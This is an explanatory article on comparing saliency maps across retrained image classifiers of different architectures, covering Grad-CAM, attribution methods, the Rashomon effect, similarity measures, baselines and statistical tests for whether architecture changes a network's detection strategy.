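# Whether Different Networks Trained on the Same Data Use Different Detection Strategies

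## What a detection strategy is and what a saliency map shows of it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, for example "tumour" or "healthy tissue", "photograph" or "generated image". Most classifiers today are neural networks. They learn the task from labelled examples, and nobody specifies in advance which part of a picture should settle the label. The detection strategy of a trained network is the evidence in the input on which its decision depends, together with the way the network combines that evidence. Researchers study it mainly with saliency maps, which score each region of an image by how much it influenced the network's output. (Much of the literature calls them heatmaps or attribution maps.)

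Networks that give the same answer can have quite different saliency maps. *Benchmarking Spatial, Spectral, and Self-Supervised Cues for Face Forgery Detection* (2026) shows maps for a forged face that six detectors all classified correctly. Convolutional networks, which build up their features from small neighbourhoods of pixels, tended to have high scores in a confined area, such as the mouth, the eyes or the seam where one face blends into another. DINOv3, a network pretrained on images without labels, had high scores spread over several facial landmarks. The paper presents its few faces only as illustrations. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports a similar result for three networks tested on images from social media. ResNet-50 labelled 79% of the images correctly, and ViT-b32 and ConvNeXt-base each labelled 81% correctly.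 Even when the three agreed on an image, their maps highlighted different regions.

Castaneda and colleagues find this unsurprising, since each network has its own layout of layers. They may be right, but they compared only one trained network per layout. A second ResNet-50, trained on the same images from a different random start, might have a map that differs just as much from the first one's. It is still unclear whether networks with different layouts, trained on the same data, use different detection strategies, and whether those differences exceed the ones between repeated trainings of a single layout. The answer determines how far one network's saliency map can be taken as a description of other networks, or of the task itself.

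### Architectures, training runs and checkpoints

An architecture fixes how many layers a network has, what each layer computes, and which layers feed into which. It leaves open the values of the weights, of which a network like ConvNeXt-base has about 88 million. A training run sets these values. It starts from random or partly random weights, passes the labelled images through the network in small batches, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to reduce the error. The weights at the end of the run are a checkpoint.

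Several parts of a training run are random. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) singles out the starting weights, the order of the images, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. A seed is the number that initialises the computer's random number generator and so fixes all these choices. Training the same architecture with a different seed normally produces a different checkpoint. Some experimenters also change the data split between runs, so that each checkpoint learns from a slightly different selection of images.

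Few groups train a whole network from scratch. Most start with a backbone already trained on a big general collection such as ImageNet, and add a head. The backbone is the large part that extracts features from the pixels, and the head is a small part that turns those features into the answer. Castaneda and colleagues used a single linear layer with dropout as the head, and got better accuracy by fine-tuning all the weights than by freezing the backbone and training only the head. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, had only 1,367 images, each with human ratings of how authentic it looked, and froze their backbones. This choice matters for any statement about seeds, because with a frozen backbone every training run has the same features, and only the head's use of them can vary.

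The architectures that will come up most often are VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet. VGG, the simplest, stacks small convolutions (filters that slide over the image and respond to local patterns), shrinks the image between groups of them, and ends in large fully connected layers. VGG-16 has sixteen layers with weights. ResNet adds shortcuts around its blocks of layers, so each block only has to compute a correction to its input. This makes very deep versions such as ResNet-152 trainable. EfficientNet filters each channel separately to save computation, and has small units that strengthen or weaken whole channels depending on the image. Its depth, width and input resolution increase together from version B0 to B7.

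Phan, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Breast Cancer Recurrence Using a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained members of all three families on the same patches of stained breast tissue to predict whether a genetic test would rate the patient's risk of recurrence as high or low. The maps of VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet101 highlighted the tumour. EfficientNet-B5's maps mainly highlighted the connective tissue around it, which the researchers did not consider a reasonable pathological feature. Yet EfficientNet-B5 had the best validation accuracy, 0.87 compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for the others. Again, there was only one checkpoint per architecture, so the difference could be due to the architecture or to chance in a single training run.

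### Predictions, representations, regions and cues

Two networks can "do the same thing" in several senses. They may make the same predictions, giving the same images the same labels or scores. They may have similar internal representations, so that images one network encodes as similar are also encoded as similar by the other. They may rely on the same regions of the image. Within a region, they may rely on the same cue, meaning the property that affects the output, such as the colour of a patch of fur or its stripes. Agreement in one of these respects does not guarantee agreement in another.

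Re Depaolini and Hasson trained ten heads on each of six frozen backbones and measured how closely the ten agreed in their predictions, representations and saliency maps. They compared maps by top-5% overlap, which takes the 5% most salient pixels of each map and divides the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either. The ten heads on DenseNet161, a convolutional network with dense connections between its layers, agreed more closely than the ten on VGG16 in their predictions (a mean correlation of 0.90 against 0.84) and in their representations (0.77 against 0.64). Their saliency maps agreed far less, with an overlap of 0.41 against 0.81. Ranking the two architectures by agreement in predictions or representations would therefore give the wrong order for the stability of their maps.

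The gap between region and cue is harder to see, because a map shows only regions. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that their method's map can locate the cat in a picture but leaves unclear why the network labels it "tiger cat" and not some other cat. In one experiment, they needed more than the maps to identify the cue. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search, and it did well on further pictures from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on their test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which was not enough to establish that the cue was gender. They also noticed that the network was labelling female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors, and that 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When they balanced the training pictures and trained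 again, accuracy rose to 90%.

Networks can also differ in how they combine evidence. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) calls a network compositional if it bases its decision on many patches jointly, so that losing a few lowers its confidence but may not change the label. A more disjunctive network reaches a confident answer from any one of several small sets of patches. The paper traces part of the difference to the type of normalization, a rescaling step. Using batch normalization, which is common in convolutional networks, made networks markedly less compositional than using layer normalization, which is common in transformers. Two networks might have similar saliency maps over an animal's ears, eyes and stripes but respond differently when the ears are hidden.

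### How Grad-CAM computes a saliency map

Nearly all the maps described so far came from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). It starts from the last convolutional layer, which outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each feature map $A^k$ records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position; in VGG-16 the grid has 14 × 14 cells. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise because its patterns are more meaningful than the edges and textures of earlier layers, and it still preserves position, which the fully connected layers after it lose.

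The user picks a class $c$ and takes the network's score for it, $y^c$, before the final step that converts scores into probabilities. A backward pass through the network yields the gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, which is the rate at which the score would change if feature map $k$ were slightly stronger in cell $(i,j)$. The average of these gradients over all $Z$ cells gives the feature map a single weight:

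$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Grad-CAM then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds them up cell by cell, and sets negative totals to zero (the function ReLU does this), so that only evidence in favour of the class remains:

$$L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are only two feature maps, one for striped fur with weight 0.5 and one for floppy ears with weight −0.2. A cell where their values are 4 and 5 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 1. A cell where their values are 1 and 5 gets −0.5, which Grad-CAM sets to 0 because it is negative. Finally, Grad-CAM enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell of VGG-16's grid covers a square of 16 × 16 pixels, so Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

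The sum over $k$ also removes the information about which cue produced the score. A cell can score 1 because of stripes in one network and because of whiskers in another, and the finished maps are the same. Re Depaolini and Hasson, whose networks output a rating instead of a class, applied the method to the rating and kept the negative totals, so their maps also mark regions that lower the rating.

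### Other definitions of importance

There are many saliency methods besides Grad-CAM because importance can be defined in many ways. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a network produces one prediction for an input with $d$ features, whereas a saliency map needs $d$ scores. Infinitely many sets of scores are compatible with that prediction, so each method has to supply its own definition of importance. The simplest is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. This is the coefficient each pixel would have in a linear approximation of the network near the image.

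Occlusion covers part of the image and measures how much the output drops. Re Depaolini and Hasson centred squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels on every pixel and averaged the three drops. The method requires no access to the network's internals, but it is slow. One image took around two hours across their sixty trained networks.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) first divides the image into patches of similar colour and texture. It then blanks out random selections of patches, 1,200 times per image in Re Depaolini and Hasson's study, and fits a linear formula that predicts the network's output from which patches are still visible. Each patch's coefficient in the formula is its saliency score. The scores are meaningful only to the extent that the formula predicts the network's output accurately.

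Integrated gradients deals with a defect of the plain gradient, which can be close to zero for a feature that the network depends on heavily, once the output has levelled off. The method fades the image in from a neutral baseline $\hat{x}$, often a black picture, and accumulates the gradient along the way:

$$a_i=(x_i-\hat{x}_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\hat{x}+t(x-\hat{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores add up exactly to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

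SHAP is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which divides a joint payoff among the players. SHAP treats image regions as the players. It adds them to an empty image in every possible order and gives each region the average change in the network's output when that region is added. There are too many orders to try them all, so in practice the software samples some of them or approximates the average.

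These definitions can produce different maps for the same checkpoint, so two maps can differ even when the strategy is the same.

### Why equal accuracy leaves the strategy open

Suppose that every forged picture in a collection carries the same trace in two patches, say a slight colour shift at the left eye and at the right eye. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the strength of the trace in the two patches. In every picture of the collection, forged or not, $z_1=z_2=z$. Now take the family of predictors

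$$f_w=w\,z_1+(1-w)\,z_2$$

For any $w$, the output on every training and test picture is $wz+(1-w)z=z$, so all members of the family give identical outputs and have the same accuracy. But the gradient with respect to the two patches is $(w,\,1-w)$. The saliency map therefore shows only the left eye when $w=1$, only the right eye when $w=0$, and both equally when $w=\tfrac12$. The predictors all use the same cue, but from different regions. More test pictures of the same kind can't distinguish them, but a picture in which the patches disagree can. For example, if $z=1$ and the left eye is covered, so that $z_1=0$, the output falls to 0.1 for the predictor with $w=0.9$ but only to 0.9 for the one with $w=0.1$.

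To see how training could set $w$, suppose it adjusts two free weights in $f=w_1z_1+w_2z_2$ by the usual method of taking small steps that reduce the squared error, with $z$ as the target. Because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are always equal, each step changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount, so their sum moves to 1 and their difference stays fixed. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3), and one that starts at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8). The two runs produce different saliency maps only because their seeds gave them different starting weights.

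Architecture can also affect which strategy a network learns. Suppose the layout passes the left patch through at double strength, so that $f=2w_1z_1+w_2z_2$. Each training step now moves $w_1$ twice as far as $w_2$, and any run that starts from weights near zero ends near (0.4, 0.2). The gradient map is then (0.8, 0.2), whatever the seed. Separate training runs of this architecture would show high within-architecture agreement, which is the similarity of their maps for the same image. Between-architecture agreement with a layout that favours the right patch would be low. In real networks, which have millions of weights, the effects of seed and architecture will rarely be so easy to separate, and they cannot be distinguished from a table of accuracies.

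Pictures collected in the wild contain many cues that occur together, as in the example of the doctors and nurses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that is not a neural network, and found that the older classifier relied on an object's surroundings, while the deep network relied on the object itself. One of the features the older classifier used was copyright text, which has nothing to do with what the picture shows and helps only if the test pictures also contain it.

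The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that predict about equally well but rely on the input differently. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to an incident agree on the facts but tell very different stories. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) illustrates it with linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty, and generally many of the resulting formulas have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such formulas, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also mentions, without details, an experiment in retraining one architecture. He trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error, each of which gave "a different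 picture".

Apicella and colleagues later made the idea more exact. They work with the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best one's. They distinguish the size of this set, how much its members' predictions disagree, and "decision-basis multiplicity", where models make the same prediction for the same input but use different evidence. To measure decision-basis multiplicity, they compare saliency maps only between models that chose the same class for the image, since models that chose different classes could be expected to have different maps anyway.

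Breiman worried about what anyone may conclude from a model that fits. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) applies this worry to statisticians who hope to recover the process behind their data. If many different models are equally good, statisticians cannot use the fit to determine which one generated the data. The same holds for the two eyes in the forged picture. A map of (1, 0) correctly describes the predictor with $w=1$, but it does not show that forgeries leave their trace only at the left eye.

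## How to design the retraining and saliency comparison

A researcher has to train each architecture several times with different seeds to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the seed. If agreement between the saliency maps is then clearly lower across architectures than within each one, the architecture affects the maps.

### A protocol

The numbers in these steps are for three architectures with ten runs each.

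1. Choose the architectures, for example VGG-16, ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B3. Fix one training set, one validation set and one held-out set of images, and use them in every run.
2. Train each architecture ten times with a new seed each time, and change nothing else between the runs of an architecture. This gives thirty checkpoints.
3. Keep the checkpoints whose validation accuracy lies within a narrow band, such as one percentage point. Choose the band before looking at any maps.
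4. Run all remaining checkpoints on the held-out images, and keep the images to which every checkpoint gives the same label.
5. Compute a saliency map of that label for every checkpoint and image, with one method and one set of options. Bring all maps to the same grid size.
6. For each image, compare every checkpoint's map with every other checkpoint's. Thirty checkpoints form 435 pairs, of which 45 lie within each architecture and 100 between any two architectures.
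7. Average each pair's similarity over the images, then average over the pairs of each kind. Do the same for maps of different images, as a baseline.
8. Correct the between-architecture figure for differences between runs, and test it with the runs as the unit.

The fixed data split matters because training on different images can also make the maps differ. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, changed the seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate, but always kept the same split. A researcher who also wants to measure the effect of the split should vary it separately. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026), a study of molecular measurements from corals, did this with 20 seeds on each of 13 data partitions.

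The networks have to match in accuracy. Otherwise, a weaker network's saliency map may differ only because it has learned less of the task. If one architecture never reaches the accuracy band, reporting it separately is better than stopping the others early, since a half-trained network may use a different strategy from a fully trained one.

The label has to match because a Grad-CAM map explains the score of one class. Apicella and colleagues restricted their comparisons for a similar reason. Networks tend to fail on the same difficult images, so this filter removes fewer images than it would if their errors were independent. With independent errors, thirty networks that were each wrong on 5% of the images would all be right on only 21%. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) retrained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing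 pictures, and at least two of the sampled networks disagreed on only about 6% of the test images. The images that remain are still easier than average, so the researcher should report how many the filter removed.

Two networks can give the same labels and still have dissimilar saliency maps. Black and colleagues prove this for classifiers with two classes. The proof starts with any such classifier and any unrelated function that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. It adds a constant to the function to make it positive wherever the classifier's label is positive, and subtracts a constant to make it negative wherever the label is negative. The resulting classifier gives every possible input the same label as the original. Adding or subtracting a constant does not change a gradient, so the new classifier has the gradients of the unrelated function, except in a thin zone around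 the boundary between the classes, where the construction joins the pieces. The proof shows only that such pairs of classifiers exist, so finding out how far the maps of real networks diverge requires experiments.

### Three depths of retraining

The way to retrain with the least compute is to freeze one pretrained backbone and train a new head in each run, as Re Depaolini and Hasson did. All the Grad-CAM maps of an image are then weighted sums of the same grids $A^k$, and only the weights $\alpha_k^c$ differ. If most of those grids have high values over the animal and low values over the grass, almost any positive weighting will produce a map that highlights the animal. High agreement therefore means that the heads use the same features in similar ways. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that it is not evidence that the architecture would learn those features again.

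Retraining only the head on a frozen backbone can miss much of the variation between networks. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies of the language network BERT from scratch with different seeds. They froze each copy and trained five heads on it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was much the same for all copies, at 62.6% give or take 1.2 points. Gender bias, measured as the correlation between a network's preference for male or female pronouns with an occupation and the actual share of women in it, ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. The heads accounted for some of this spread, but the seed of the original training made a large contribution of its own. Training a hundred heads on one copy of BERT would have missed that contribution. The bias measure is not a saliency map, but there is no obvious reason why saliency maps would not also vary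 with the original seed.

Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint lets the backbone change, but every run starts from the same backbone weights. The runs differ only in the random initialisation of the head, the order of the images and dropout. They may stay close to their common starting point, which would make within-architecture agreement higher than it would be for independently initialised networks of the same architecture. Papers do not always make the shared starting point clear. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, describe their repeated networks as randomly initialised, but they loaded weights pretrained on ImageNet and replaced only the final layer.

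Head-only training and fine-tuning both usually start from a single pretrained checkpoint per architecture, so a difference between VGG-16 and ResNet-152 may come from the particular checkpoints rather than the architectures. More training runs from the same two checkpoints can't show which explanation is right.

Training from scratch removes this problem. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, changing only the starting weights. Accuracy stayed between 84.4% and 85.9%. For each layer, the researchers measured which pictures each copy encoded as similar, then compared these similarity patterns across copies. The patterns matched closely in the first layer, but by the last layer the shared variance had fallen to 44%, a drop comparable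 to that from training on entirely different pictures of the same classes. Grad-CAM usually takes its feature maps from the last convolutional layer, so freezing the backbone removes variation where it is likely to be large.

Even training from scratch does not capture variation from the choice of training images, the labelling, or settings such as the learning rate. It also needs far more images than many tasks have, and few people build detectors this way. For a claim about detectors in use, the best design is probably to obtain several independently pretrained checkpoints of each architecture and fine-tune each checkpoint a few times. Runs that share a checkpoint then count as one group, and Sellam and colleagues recommend averaging over each group before doing any statistics. The obstacle is the computation required, since pretraining one copy of BERT took about four and a half days on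 16 of Google's specialised chips.

### Four measures of similarity

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores that two maps assign to pixel $i$, and let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the averages. The Pearson correlation is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the two maps differ only in brightness or contrast, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A few very high scores can dominate it. The Spearman correlation replaces each score by its rank and then applies the same formula, so the order of the unimportant pixels counts as much as the order of the important ones. For example, suppose two maps of four pixels have scores (10, 3, 2, 1) and (10, 1, 2, 3). The one important pixel has the same score in both maps, but the order of the other three is reversed. The Pearson correlation is 0.92 and the Spearman correlation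 is 0.20.

Top-k overlap, the ratio of shared to combined top pixels, leaves out the rest of the map. In the example, the top 25% of each map is the same single pixel, so the overlap is 1.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes from research on image quality. It compares the two maps in small windows by their means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$, and averages the result over all windows:

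$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero, but they also make SSIM exactly 1 in any window where both maps are blank. Suppose each map is blank except for one bright spot covering 5% of the image, and the two spots don't overlap. Then about 90% of the windows are blank in both maps, so SSIM is roughly 0.9 even though the top-5% overlap is zero.

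*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of a related test, which compares a network's maps before and after its weights are replaced by random numbers. The paper cites evidence that SSIM scores can stay deceptively high because structure from the input image survives the replacement. When a map has the same value everywhere, correlation is undefined, and the paper counts the similarity as 0. Grad-CAM produces such a map whenever no cell has a positive total. This rule is reasonable for a retraining study too, as long as the researcher reports how many maps it affected.

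Saliency maps can also be compared in other ways. Watson and colleagues train a simple classifier to tell two networks' maps apart, and the worse it does, the more consistent they score the maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares the importance of whole image regions. Its correlations between networks' region scores were stable across seeds for ResNet50 and InceptionV3, although the paper notes that attribution maps themselves can vary with the seed. Agreement about regions is therefore a weaker claim than agreement about pixels. Pearson correlation and top-k overlap make a good pair for the main comparison, because Pearson correlation uses the whole map and top-k overlap uses only its peaks.

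### Chance levels and centre bias

A similarity score means little without the score that unrelated maps would get. For top-k overlap there is a simple formula. If each map selects a fraction $p$ of the pixels at random, the two selections share a fraction $p^2$ of the image and together cover $2p-p^2$. The expected overlap is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

The overlap expected by chance is 0.026 for the top 5%, 0.081 for the top 15% and 0.143 for the top 25%. An overlap of 0.15 is therefore nearly six times the chance level at 5% but barely above it at 25%.

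The formula assumes that the selected pixels are scattered, but the highest-valued pixels in a Grad-CAM map usually form one or two blobs. Suppose an image is divided into twenty equal squares, and the 5% of pixels selected from each map fill exactly one square. Two random maps will match one time in twenty, so the average overlap is 0.05, about twice what the formula gives.

Some indices include the correction, so 0 means random selection and 1 means identical selection. The coral study used one to compare the molecular features selected using a network's saliency scores. When only the seed changed, the index was between 0.00 and 0.06, whereas a t-test, which has no random start, selected identical features every time. Including a method that should select the same features every time helps check that the index and the software work.

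Saliency maps from two networks can also overlap because images have similar layouts. Photographers put their subject in the middle of the picture, and lungs are always in about the same part of a chest X-ray, so both networks may give that area high scores whatever the image contains. Arun and colleagues measured how strong this effect can be. They compared saliency maps with the areas radiologists had marked as showing signs of pneumonia. As a baseline, they averaged all the marked areas in the training and validation images and used the same map for every X-ray. This baseline located the pneumonia better than seven of the eight saliency methods.

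The remedy is to compare maps of different images. Within-architecture agreement can be measured by comparing one run's map of image 1 with another run's map of image 2, and between-architecture agreement by comparing VGG-16's map of image 1 with ResNet-152's map of image 2. Any similarity that remains does not come from the content of a particular image.

Black and colleagues used a baseline of this kind, though they took both maps from the same network. Their Fashion-MNIST results show why the baseline matters. Gradient maps of the same image from networks trained with different seeds had a Pearson correlation of 0.61, but so did a single network's maps of different images. By SSIM, the retrained networks' maps of the same image were less similar (0.25) than a single network's maps of different images (0.50). Yet the retrained networks shared 26% of their five most salient pixels for the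 same image, compared with none for different images. The result was much clearer for a ResNet50 fine-tuned on microscope images of bowel tissue, with a correlation of 0.92 between retrained networks and 0.00 for different images.

A fixed threshold can't replace this baseline. When Arun and colleagues compared retrained networks, they counted an SSIM above 0.5 as a pass because 0.5 is the midpoint between no similarity and identity. But on Fashion-MNIST, saliency maps for different images in the same network also reach 0.5. For another test in the same paper, they set the threshold using pairs of different images, which would have been the better method for both tests.

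If the baseline correlation is well above zero, the researcher can average each checkpoint's maps over all images and subtract that average from each of the checkpoint's maps. This removes the part that is the same for every image, such as a bright centre. The next step uses the correlations between the subtracted maps, which reflect only what is specific to each image.

### Correcting for differences between runs

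Even if two architectures led to the same strategy on average, their individual maps would differ to the extent that each architecture's runs differ among themselves. A between-architecture correlation therefore has to be judged against the within-architecture ones. Suppose each map is the sum of a part that all runs of the architecture share and a part peculiar to the run, and that the peculiar parts are unrelated to each other and to the shared parts. The correlation between the shared parts of architectures $a$ and $b$ is then

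$$r_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{ab}}{\sqrt{r_{aa}\,r_{bb}}}$$

Here $r_{ab}$ is the between-architecture correlation, and $r_{aa}$ and $r_{bb}$ are the within-architecture correlations. Psychologists have long used this correction for test scores that contain random error.

Suppose $r_{ab}$ is 0.30. If both within-architecture correlations are 0.90, the corrected value is 0.30/0.90 = 0.33. Runs of the same architecture then agree closely, but the two architectures have little in common. If both within-architecture correlations are 0.40, the corrected value is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Runs of the same architecture then differ a great deal, but most of what is stable in one architecture's maps is also present in the other's. A raw correlation of 0.30 is therefore compatible with either little or much shared strategy, so far as maps can reveal it.

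The correction becomes unreliable when the runs agree poorly. If the true within-architecture correlation in the second case could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.50, the corrected value could be anywhere from 1.00 down to 0.60. The formula also applies only to correlations. Top-k overlap and SSIM have no such simple relation to a shared part, so their within- and between-architecture figures have to be reported side by side.

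The correction also depends on how much of the network is retrained. With a frozen backbone, all runs have the same features, so $r_{aa}$ may be close to 1 and the correction then changes almost nothing. Pretraining a new backbone for each run might instead give an $r_{aa}$ of 0.40. A raw value of 0.30 from a head-only study could therefore correspond to a corrected value of 0.33 or 0.75 for the architectures themselves.

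Averaging the maps of several runs is another way to reduce the part peculiar to each run. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the correlation between two averages of $n$ runs each, when single runs correlate at $r$:

$$r_n=\frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

For $r=0.40$ and $n=10$, this is 4/4.6 = 0.87. The averaged maps from the two architectures then correlate at 0.75 × 0.87 = 0.65, up from 0.30 for single maps. When the runs already agree at 0.90, averaging ten of them raises the correlation between architectures only from 0.30 to 0.33. In practice, Black and colleagues found that the averaged maps became more similar as they averaged over more networks, up to twenty.

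Agreement within an architecture and agreement between architectures must both be measured on single maps, or both on averages of the same number of maps. Re Depaolini and Hasson compare single maps within architectures and ten-map averages between them, which, if anything, makes the architectures look more alike than they are. The 0.65 for averaged maps and the 0.40 for single maps therefore don't show that different architectures agree better than runs of the same one.

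An average may also not match any individual network. In the earlier example of the forged face, suppose half the runs rely on the left eye and half on the right. The average map would show both eyes, even though no run uses both. Plotting all 45 pairwise correlations, instead of reporting only their mean, would reveal the two groups because the values would be either very high or very low.

### Why runs are the unit

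Ten runs of an architecture form 45 pairs, so 500 images give 22,500 within-architecture correlations. Almost any difference would be significant in a standard test that treated these as independent. But the experimenter has sampled only ten of the networks that the architecture could produce, and adding images describes those ten more precisely without giving any information about an eleventh. The 45 pairs are not independent either, because each run belongs to nine of them, so one odd run lowers the correlations in all nine.

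Treating pixels as the unit of analysis is even worse. Watson and colleagues tried two standard tests of whether two networks' saliency scores have the same distribution. Whenever the seeds differed, the p-value was so small that the software returned zero. The tests could show that the maps differed, but not which architecture was more consistent.

Sellam and colleagues also distinguish claims about particular checkpoints from claims about the procedure that produced them. They compared two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, using 25 checkpoints for each and testing them on 60 occupations. Their method, a form of bootstrap, repeatedly resamples the checkpoints and occupations with replacement and recalculates the difference between the two approaches, which shows how much that difference depends on which checkpoints and occupations were sampled. When they resampled only the checkpoints,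 p was 0.005, and when they resampled only the occupations, it was 0.053. Resampling both gave 0.132, so the lower values came from treating one of the two samples as if it were complete.

The same resampling can give a margin of error for agreement within and between architectures. If a run is drawn twice, the comparison of that run with itself should be excluded, because the correlation would be 1. Sellam and colleagues' mathematical guarantee covers scores computed from one checkpoint at a time, but agreement is computed from two, so with only a few runs the margin is a rough guide.

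A label-permutation test is simpler when the question is only whether two architectures differ. First calculate how much greater agreement is within the architectures than between them:

$$T=\tfrac12(r_{aa}+r_{bb})-r_{ab}$$

A permutation test then randomly reassigns the architecture names across all runs of both architectures, keeping each run's maps together, and recalculates $T$ each time. If the architecture makes no difference, $T$ for the true assignment should not stand out. The p-value is the share of assignments, including the true one, whose $T$ is at least as large as $T$ for the true assignment.

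The number of runs sets a lower limit on this p-value. With three runs of each architecture, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six runs get the first name. Swapping the two names leaves $T$ unchanged, so only ten of these assignments are distinct. Even if the true assignment has the largest $T$, p is 1/10, however many images there are. The lowest possible p-value is 1/35 (about 0.029) with four runs each and 1/126 (about 0.008) with five. A study of three architectures involves three such tests, and dividing the usual 0.05 among them gives a threshold of 0.017, so the study needs at least five runs per architecture.

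A small p-value shows that the runs of the two architectures are not interchangeable, but this may be only because one architecture is more consistent than the other. If the shared parts are identical and the within-architecture correlations are 0.90 and 0.40, the between-architecture correlation is √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60, and $T$ is 0.05, not zero. The corrected value is 1 in this case, which is why it should accompany the p-value.

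### What each outcome permits

In the simple model behind the correction, $r_{ab}$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{r_{aa}\,r_{bb}}$, but it can exceed one of the two within-architecture values if the other architecture is much more consistent. Arun and colleagues reported a similar result as surprising. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, two of their eight saliency methods gave more similar maps between an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet121 than between two InceptionV3 networks. They had only two runs of InceptionV3 and did not measure agreement between DenseNet121 runs, so a more consistent DenseNet121 and chance are both possible explanations.

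In the table, agreement is "high" if it is close to 1 and well above the baseline from different images. The within-architecture column assumes that both architectures give a similar value.

| Within-architecture agreement | Between-architecture agreement | Conclusion permitted |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The maps depend little on the seed or on the choice among these architectures. One network's map is a fair guide to the others', for images on which they give the same label. |
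| High | Low | The maps depend on the architecture, or on the one pretrained checkpoint behind all its runs. One network's map can represent other runs of that kind, but not the other architecture. |
| Low | Low, but high after correction | The maps vary from run to run, and the architecture adds little. A single map represents only its own checkpoint, while an average over many runs may describe what both architectures share. |
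| Low | Low, even after correction | The maps depend on both the run and the architecture. A single map represents only its own checkpoint, and an average over runs at most its own architecture. |
| Low | High | None about the architectures yet. Likely causes are too few runs, or a comparison of single maps with averages. |

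## When maps differ although the strategy may not

A saliency map depends on the saliency method as well as on the network. Some methods produce similar maps for almost any network, which can hide a difference in strategy. Others are sensitive to the size of a layer's grid or to a normalization step, so two architectures can produce different maps even if they use the same strategy. Retraining doesn't solve this problem, because the architecture still affects the method in every training run.

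### Maps that hardly depend on the weights

An edge detector is a fixed formula that highlights sharp changes of brightness in an image. Given a photograph of a bird, it produces an outline of the bird that could pass for a saliency map, although no network is involved. A researcher who used these outlines as saliency maps would find perfect agreement between VGG-16 and ResNet-152, whatever strategies the two networks use.

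In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests to find which saliency methods share this defect. In the parameter test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. They randomised the layers cumulatively from output to input, and also one at a time with the others intact. In the label test, they trained one architecture on correct labels and again on shuffled ones. The second network could only memorise its training images. It classified over 95% of them correctly but did no better than chance on new images. A method whose maps stay the same in these tests cannot show what a network has learned.

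The researchers ran the parameter test on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and both tests on smaller networks trained on pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, even when no learned weights were left. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail, also failed.

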